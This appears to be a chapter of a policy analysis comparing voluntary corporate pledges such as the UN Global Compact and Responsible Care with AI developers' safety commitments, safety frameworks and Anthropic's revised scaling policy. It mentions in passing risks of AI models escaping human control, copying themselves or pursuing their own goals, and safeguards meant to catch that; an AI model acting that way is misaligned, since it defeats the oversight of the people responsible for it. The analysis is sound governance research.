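Investors can also push companies to behave better, but mainly after something has gone wrong. *Incident Driven ESG Engagement* (2026), a study of one investor's dealings with the firms it owns shares in, finds that harmful incidents made the investor significantly more likely to contact a firm. This gives firms a reason to avoid visible harm, but little reason to keep a promise if nobody would notice a breach.

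### A forum for learning

The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, proposed the Global Compact to business leaders in 1999, and the UN launched it the next year. It asked companies to support nine principles on human rights, labour and the environment, and added a tenth, on corruption, in 2004. Its main designer was John Ruggie, a leading constructivist scholar then working for Annan. He planned it as a "learning forum" where companies would describe how they had applied the principles. UN agencies, unions and campaign groups would discuss these cases with them and agree on what counted as good practice. Ruggie expected this to help companies internalise the principles.

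Ruggie did not propose a binding code because he thought the UN General Assembly would never pass a meaningful one and the UN could not have policed it. Nike alone had more than 750 suppliers in 52 countries. He estimated that auditing the suppliers of all American consumer imports would take 55,000 inspectors, more than the staff of the UN and its agencies. He also argued that some principles were still too vague to enforce, since even their supporters disagreed about when a company becomes complicit in abuses. But he admitted that learning gives no direct leverage over "determined laggards". He also suspected that Nestlé was interested in the Compact because of criticism of its breast-milk substitutes.

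To join, a company only had to send a letter of support from its chief executive. It then had to report its progress every year, but nobody at the Compact verified the reports. Until the rules changed in 2009, a new member could go four years without submitting one before the Compact removed it.

In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, Berliner and Prakash (2014) tested whether this design worked. They followed 2,950 large, publicly traded American firms from 2000 to 2010, of which 42 joined the Compact. Analysts rated each firm annually on lists of "strengths" and "concerns". Most strengths, such as a recycling programme or a written human rights policy, are cheap to acquire. Concerns, such as hazardous waste or labour abuses at suppliers, are expensive to remove. Earlier research had found that a firm's environmental concerns were related to its actual pollution, while its strengths were not.

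After joining, members gained about 1.1 more strengths than non-members did over the same period, but also about 0.5 more concerns. Concerns still rose when Berliner and Prakash compared members only with firms of similar size and profits. They conclude that members benefited from the UN's good reputation while avoiding expensive changes, a practice critics call "bluewashing" after the colour of the UN flag.

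The estimates depend on only 42 members. Members also had more concerns than other firms before they joined, so some may have joined because they were in trouble. A firm that joins as a scandal breaks will look worse afterwards even if the Compact has no effect on it. Berliner and Prakash tried to deal with this by predicting membership from how many other firms in the same sector had joined, but a scandal can affect a whole sector. The study is therefore better evidence that the Compact failed to produce costly improvements in these firms than that it made them worse.

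### Responsible Care without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created the Responsible Care programme and required its members to adopt it. Canadian producers described their own version as "an ethic, an attitude, a method of thinking", according to *Voluntary Codes*, so the industry at least presented the programme as an attempt to change what companies valued.

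The American programme listed over 100 management practices but did not say how far a firm had to cut its pollution. Each firm set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' emissions with those of other chemical firms. They used the toxic emissions reports required by American law, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above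 or below that level.

Members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. In a stricter analysis that compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that analysis relied on firms that joined or left after 1990, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990 only non-members improved faster than before, perhaps because outside pressure had shifted to firms that the programme's name did not protect.

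A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), corrected more carefully for the kind of firm that joins. It examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants. If this is right, the members' poor record was not only due to the kind of firm that joined.

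### Why firms adopt rules they do not follow

Both programmes seem to have led to decoupling. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their policies and offices because others expect a proper organisation to have them. When these formal rules would get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps the two apart and avoids close inspection. Decoupling can happen without anyone lying, as when a head office sincerely adopts a policy on waste but continues to judge its plant managers by how much they produce.

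A simple model shows why decoupling is likely when a pledge brings credit and nobody checks it. Suppose a company gains g in reputation by joining a programme. Keeping the promise costs c and brings the company a benefit b, which includes any value its leaders place on the result. If it breaks the promise, there is a chance q that outsiders will find out, which would cost it s. Keeping the promise is better than breaking it if

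b + qs > c.

The credit g does not appear in the formula because the company gets it whether or not it keeps its promise. If nobody checks, q is close to zero, and only companies with b greater than c will keep their promises. A famous sponsor such as the UN makes g larger, which attracts more members but gives them no further reason to keep their promises.

Suppose g is 3, b is 1 and c is 5. Without checks, joining and doing nothing is worth 3 to the company, while joining and keeping the promise is worth −1. If checks raise q to 0.5 and exposure would cost 10, joining and doing nothing is worth −2. Keeping the promise is now the better choice for a member, but the company would do better not to join. Berliner and Prakash warn that strict programmes may have few members for this reason.

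A programme can also work by raising b, either by teaching managers that an improvement pays for itself or by leading them to care more about the result.

### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

Responsible Care may have worked better for safety than for pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, before the programme required outside certification. It estimated that membership prevented about three serious accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%.

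The size of this effect is doubtful. In the raw data, members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The estimate implies that members' plants would have had a rate of 4.3 without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants, which seems high. When the researchers matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

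In a presentation of *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why safety could improve when pollution did not. Accidents cost the company money through insurance and legal liability, and managers can prevent many of them by paying more attention. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment and may bring no profit, especially where the law doesn't restrict the chemical. In the model, b is high and c is low for safety, while the reverse is true for pollution. Chief executives also had to sign annual reports, and executives from leading firms put pressure on the others at regional meetings.

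This looks more like learning and peer pressure than a change of preferences. Managers who had come to care more about the people living near their plants should have tried to reduce emissions as well as explosions. Members' safety advantage also seems to have faded. In a 2014 conference draft, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant reduction in members' accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that other firms may have caught up, as one would expect if the programme had mostly spread useful information.

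### Certification and expulsion

Responsible Care became stricter over time. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 facilities owned by members and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Just over half responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities could or would provide the information. From 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor.

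*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna 2019) analysed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Berliner and Prakash had cited an earlier draft (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013) as showing that members began to pollute less than non-members after certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic 2018) studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

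These results do not show that incentives are useless. Auditors certified the firms' management practices, so a company could pass by having a sound plan for reducing waste, however much it polluted. Certification made it riskier to have no plan but did not directly penalise pollution. The data also end only five years after certification became compulsory, so they may miss later reductions, since firms often cut emissions in large steps when they replace equipment.

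Certification has a mixed record in other industries. Berliner and Prakash cite research by Potoski and Prakash that found American facilities certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, complied better with clean-air law. They also cite a British study that found no improvement in regulatory performance.

Outside checks seem to have been more effective in the American nuclear industry, where a regulator could act on the results. King and Lenox report that the industry's association twice gave its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The industry also had few firms and limited competition, so the threat of closure may not be the only reason its programme worked.

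The Global Compact relied on expulsion. When UN inspectors criticised its weak entry criteria and monitoring, the Compact replied that it had excluded more than 2,000 companies (Common Dreams, 2011). It expelled another 657 in 2014 (Sustainable Brands, *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*). In October 2015 it expelled 130 companies, while only 116 joined (Rasche, 2015, *UN Global Compact Expels More Participants than New Participants Join*).

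But the Compact expelled these companies for failing to report, and a company that treated its workers badly could stay as long as it reported. The rule therefore gave members a stronger reason to write reports than to change what they did. It may also have removed the wrong companies. Rasche, Gwozdz and colleagues (2022), in *Which firms leave multi-stakeholder initiatives?*, analysed 15,853 current and former participants and found that small and medium-sized firms were more likely to leave than large and listed ones. The Compact appears to have had the least effect on listed companies.

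### Which companies changed after joining

The best evidence that the Compact changed some companies comes from a study by the business scholars Jun Li and Andrew Wu. An early version covered 6,420 companies that joined between 2007 and 2016, according to Kosdrosky (2017), in *Private companies more likely to embrace corporate responsibility*. They measured conduct with a database of harmful incidents involving each company, compiled from more than 80,000 media, regulatory and commercial sources. Privately owned companies reduced such incidents by 6.3% per month after joining. Listed companies did not, except those with well-known consumer brands.

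The published version, Li and Wu's *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?* (2020), confirms the contrast between private and listed companies. Li and Wu attribute it mainly to conflicts between shareholders and the other people a company affects. They found that differences in who joined and in media coverage could not explain it. Berliner and Prakash's sample contained only listed companies, so their finding may not apply to private ones.

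For consumer brands, the likely reason is an incentive, since shoppers may punish a company that behaves badly. Private owners are more interesting for the constructivist account because they can accept lower profits for something they care about. The Compact may have taught them to care, or they may already have cared and used it to learn what to do. The study measured incidents, not owners' aims, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

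Membership also seems to make large companies more open. In *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints*, Thrall (2021) studied how the world's largest multinationals reacted when campaigners or unions accused them of human rights abuses. Members of the Compact were 14.6 percentage points more likely to answer publicly, with a margin of error from 5.2 to 24.0. The difference remained when Thrall compared companies named in the same complaint.

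Thrall's explanation relies on reputation. A public answer draws attention to the accusation, but a member can point to its link with the UN and present the abuse as a lapse. Members often mentioned this link even when it had nothing to do with the complaint. Answering does not mean the abuse stops, but it gives campaigners a statement they can check.

Ruggie predicted that experience with the Compact would make leading companies want firmer rules, partly to protect themselves from competitors with lower standards. There are signs of this. In February 2025 the UN Global Compact declared its support for laws that require companies to look for human rights and environmental harms in their business. That August, more than 200 businesses and investors joined other organisations in urging the EU to preserve the core of its rules on the subject. Some of these companies may have come to care about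 the harms, while others may mainly want their competitors to bear the same costs. If the EU weakens its rules, the companies that care about the harms will probably keep their standards, while the others will have a reason to lower theirs.

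## How far AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Companies that build advanced AI have also made public promises that nobody could penalise them for breaking. They made most of these promises to governments, some at international summits. Researchers have had only about three years to check whether the companies kept them, and must rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

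### Four sets of promises

In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They agreed, for example, to try to provoke their own models into dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The companies intended to follow the commitments until laws on the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor compliance.

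In February 2024, twenty technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference. The signatories included developers such as OpenAI and platforms such as TikTok and X. They promised to help stop deceptive AI-made audio, video and images from misleading voters in that year's elections. They agreed to tell the public what they were doing, but they appointed nobody to check. Because the accord covered only one year's elections, it also provides little evidence about whether such promises last.

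Three months later, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to the text reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The framework had to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and set out what the company would do if a model reached one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the risks back below the threshold.

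The Seoul text also repeats all eight White House commitments in a single sentence, so the summit adopted a list that one government had already negotiated. It lets companies change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. It leaves checking largely to the companies, which must say how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing them.

The newest promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. Six governments signed (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), along with ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four non-profit organisations, according to the Canadian government's list in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).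 The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Developers that signed promised to publish their models' known risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt a model's operation. The governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations, in standard formats, in a common repository. They plan to use the international network of government AI institutes for this work.

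The Paris Call has no more force than the earlier promises. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions. BetaKit reports that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that such agreements had not worked before. His judgement is harsher than the record of the earlier promises supports.

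### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the commitments. The three indicators for the commitment on model weights are whether a company stores them securely, limits access to staff who need it, and has a programme to detect insider threats. The team looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

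Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple did worst, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores also varied a lot between the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
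| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The paper's summary gives the last figure as 17%. The two figures differ in whether Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets zero or full marks for protecting model weights. Protecting weights is the lowest-scoring commitment under either figure.

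The score for marking AI-made content is somewhat inflated, because companies that make no audio or images got full credit. But the eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Six of the eight help run a coalition that sets an industry standard for labelling such content, so they already had a way to comply.

The researchers scored a company zero on an indicator whenever they found no public evidence, although only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to describe how, so some companies that scored zero may have had protections they didn't disclose. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all published enough to score two-thirds on weight security, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without much danger.

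The method can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction even where a company did something else that undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting sexual exploitation there.

When a commitment had several parts, companies mostly did the easy ones. All sixteen belonged to a forum for sharing information, a consortium run by the US government's AI institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps sell them, but only five published the results of safety evaluations.

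The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the difference is a selection effect like the one von Stein found among countries that accepted the IMF's rules. Six of the first seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. Membership of the forum, or being a large developer of advanced models, therefore predicts a company's score better than an early signature does.

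The study does not compare the signatories with companies that did not sign, or with the signatories' own earlier behavior, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. For example, companies would probably have described their models' abilities even without a promise to the White House.

Repeating the study could reveal more about why companies complied. The administration that collected the promises left office in January 2025, three weeks after the researchers' cut-off. The new administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the commitments. If scores fell after the White House lost interest, that would suggest companies had complied mainly to please it. If scores held up, conviction and concern for their reputation with customers and staff would remain possible explanations.

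### How many companies published a framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a framework is a public document. Eleven companies had published one by about the deadline, according to an early version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. xAI's was only a draft. Ten of the eleven were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other was Magic, a smaller developer that signed later. Nvidia brought the total to twelve by March 2025.

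The total then stopped rising. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve that December, when there were twenty signatories. A later version of METR's index names six that had published nothing: Mistral in France, Inflection in the United States, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu in China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its own devices.

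*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the first AI summit, also counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. This count includes revisions of older documents, so it does not mean that twelve companies adopted the practice that year.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test by checking whether the sixteen original signatories had met every part of the promise. Shortly after the deadline it concluded that most had not, and it named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta had published a framework by then, so the two counts differ mainly in whether publishing a framework is enough to keep the promise.

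### What the frameworks leave out

METR's review also records which elements each of the twelve frameworks contains.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for models in use | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| Arrangements for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
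| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every signatory promised in Seoul to set thresholds and, in the extreme case, to halt development. The elements that many frameworks omit are mostly those that could delay a product. Four of the twelve frameworks have no conditions for halting development, but all twelve explain how the company may change the framework.

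Even a promise to halt development costs a company nothing until an AI model reaches the threshold that triggers it. In the model of a company's pledge, the cost of keeping a promise, c, is small when the promise is to publish a document, and the chance of exposure is close to one because anyone can see whether the document exists. When the promise is to stop work on a profitable AI model, c may be enormous, and outsiders may have no way to know that the AI model has reached the threshold, since the company usually runs the tests.

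*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best existing one on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially by copying from each other's frameworks.

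The companies never agreed to meet the standards of nuclear power, so their low scores do not show that they broke promises. But under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and Stelling and colleagues found thresholds that depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and specify nothing to measure. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and several judged their own risks relative to those of competitors. A company with such a framework can release a risky model without clearly breaking its commitments.

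Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, although they are supposed to give one under the Seoul text. xAI's draft, for example, had specific capability thresholds that the company left out of the final version in August 2025.

Companies have kept some burdensome promises. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their thresholds, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is better evidence that companies keep their commitments than the existence of a document, because safeguards take money and staff, and can annoy customers when they block harmless requests. But the companies still released the models, so these cases don't show what they would do if keeping the promise meant giving up a release.

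By 2026 the promise to stop looked weaker. In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that those four companies and xAI had recently published or updated fuller versions of their frameworks. This resembles the decoupling in Responsible Care and the Global Compact, except that some AI companies changed the promise itself.

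### Whether the summits caused the frameworks

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed in Seoul. METR, a non-profit, had proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, METR was the norm entrepreneur and a few companies were early adopters, before governments made the practice an international standard.

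Governments may still have influenced the first three policies. The UK government (2023) had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Anthropic published its policy less than two months before that summit. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit. Companies may have wanted a policy to present at the summits, just as governments may cut emissions early because they expect a treaty. But the Seoul promise required little that Anthropic and OpenAI were not already doing.

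The case that the commitments had an effect is much stronger for the companies that adopted frameworks later. Thirteen of the sixteen original signatories had no framework when they signed, and seven of them had published one by about the deadline. Several of these, including Microsoft's, Amazon's and xAI's draft, came out within a few days of the Paris summit. A public deadline would explain why so many companies acted in the same week, while a gradual change of conviction or a sudden discovery about risk would not.

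None of the other six original signatories had published a full framework by the end of 2025. Missing the deadline seems to have done them little harm, and once the summit was over they had less reason to hurry. The deadline therefore seems to have worked through publicity, by setting a date on which journalists and campaigners would count the published frameworks. There is little sign that it persuaded companies a framework was worth having for its own sake.

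A framework can still have unintended effects. It may lead a company to hire people to run the tests, and those people then have a reason to defend the tests, much as the offices that new EU members set up to handle EU law had a reason to defend that law. It is hard to tell from the published documents how often this has happened. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for the involvement of internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

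### Copying the form

One reading of this record is that frameworks are spreading as a norm. Serious developers of advanced AI are now expected to have one, much as modern states in the 1960s were expected to have a science council. If so, some late adopters would probably adopt frameworks without sharing the concerns behind them.

Cohere published the kind of framework it had promised but rejected many of the beliefs that had led others to invent such frameworks. The early ones were mainly about catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes human control. Cohere's framework leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of models that copy themselves, because the company considers research on these dangers still too immature. It covers harms such as discrimination and insecure code. Cohere did more than copy, however, because it gave reasons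 for its omissions, which most of the other companies did not.

Companies that want to copy existing frameworks also have plenty of help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* sets out what a framework should contain, and METR offers example drafts. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write its framework. They ranked G42's framework third of the twelve they scored, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The ranking is harder to interpret because the scorers' employer helped write the framework, but it also suggests that outside experts can improve a framework, as UNESCO's consultants did with draft laws on science.

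The evidence from China is mixed. In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, an industry alliance released safety pledges by 17 Chinese companies, which it updated in 2025. According to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, these pledges mirror the Seoul commitments. Most of the companies had never signed those commitments, which suggests that the norm had spread beyond the summits. But Zhipu, the only Chinese company that signed in Seoul, had published no framework by late 2025, and neither had 01.AI or Minimax, which signed later.

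Pressure from their own government may matter more to Chinese companies than what foreign competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) finds that domestic rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents make Chinese firms more accountable than Western ones on some measures. A Chinese company could therefore be fairly careful without a framework, or sign a pledge because officials in Beijing wanted it to.

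### Reputation and expected laws

Companies may instead publish frameworks to protect their reputations and prepare for regulation. That would explain why they tend to keep the promises that outsiders can see and that require little of them. It would also explain the rush before the Paris summit and the lack of progress afterwards.

Laws have since given companies a more direct incentive. The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable models, and companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that the five developers published their fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

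Mistral's behaviour also fits this pattern. By December 2025, ten months after the Seoul deadline, it had signed the EU code but had published no framework. A promise to two foreign governments seems to have mattered less to Mistral than a law in its home market, although signing the code does not prove that the company has followed it.

Regulation may also make companies promise less. The Californian law penalises a company for violating its own framework, so each firm commitment in the document adds to the risk of a fine. A company can reduce that risk by replacing "will" with "may", without changing anything it does. Downs and colleagues similarly argued that governments avoid treaties they might not be able to keep. A regulator that wants firm commitments may therefore have to specify some of them itself.

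The two readings can both be true, since the norm may determine what kind of document a company writes, while publicity and law determine when. Neither reading requires a company to have changed its preferences. A company may copy its peers to look respectable, or publish a framework to satisfy a regulator, and still prefer an early release to a safe one.

Voluntary actions that go beyond the law could be better evidence of companies' aims. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance document but kept its older voluntary policy, which Stelling and colleagues considered more comprehensive. A company that only wanted to obey the law would not have needed both, though one that wanted a reputation for safety might have. Two months later, Anthropic replaced the voluntary policy with a new version.

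## Why AI companies revise or keep commitments when costs rise

The new version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's best-known promise. Since 2023 Anthropic had said that it would stop work on a model if its safeguards fell short. At the time of the change, the company was finding it hard to show that its models were still below one of the policy's thresholds.

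### A promise to pause and its escape clause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 set out levels of capability and the protections the company would need before a model reached each one. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if the protections were not ready. It called this a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

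The policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help to prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, though Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act. From that point the promise depended on what competitors did. Many people still took it as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

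Anthropic's public log of the policy's versions lists some earlier, smaller revisions (Anthropic 2026). After the first year, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it added new thresholds, and in May it stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

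One threshold was AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that doubles the pace of AI progress.

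Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The unconditional commitments are fairly modest. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and an outside reviewer will check each year whether it has followed its main procedures. Security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model is now only a recommendation to the industry.

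Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong protections and could weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.3, and none of the updates had restored the promise. Under version 3.1, Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but it has no duty to do so. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports.

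### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger from AI depends on every leading developer. It says that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

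The other argument is that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and adds that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

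Karnofsky gives a rare inside account of how a company's voluntary promise works. If the promise had meant nothing, Anthropic could have declared a threshold crossed and carried on, and nobody would have felt any pressure. Breaking it openly would evidently have been embarrassing or worse. But the promise created pressure to understate the risk as well as to reduce it. The coastal government whose shipowners moved oil to barges that nobody counted faced a similar temptation to cheat on the measure.

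Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's policy change, mainly because it makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publish a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and release the model anyway, which they expect to provoke a much weaker reaction. They also worry that competitors will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

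Closer study of the policy led to a more favourable view of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Keeping the promise would have meant either pausing and falling behind, or using the escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. On this view, it was better to drop the promise openly and explain why. The new risk reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the company has not lowered any existing protections. However, it still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

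The argument by Anthropic's leaders that the revision was honest is persuasive if the company was never going to pause, and they say they had always thought a pause unlikely. That would mean the promise was worth less than it appeared from the start. The revision does not prove that they never cared about the danger, since in the model of compliance even a government that cares about spills stops inspecting once inspections cost enough. But they gave up the promise before it had required them to pause, and that counts against them.

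Amodei has written that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. If so, the company gave up some of its competitive position for the sake of caution in the same months that it withdrew its promise to do so. This is the opposite of decoupling, in which an organisation keeps a formal commitment but does not act on it.

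### Disputes over what a framework requires

Other companies kept their rules and argued about what the rules meant. The Midas Project made the following three accusations. Both the accusations and the companies' answers come from an article by Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company replied that its framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter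 on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, concluded that the wording was clear.

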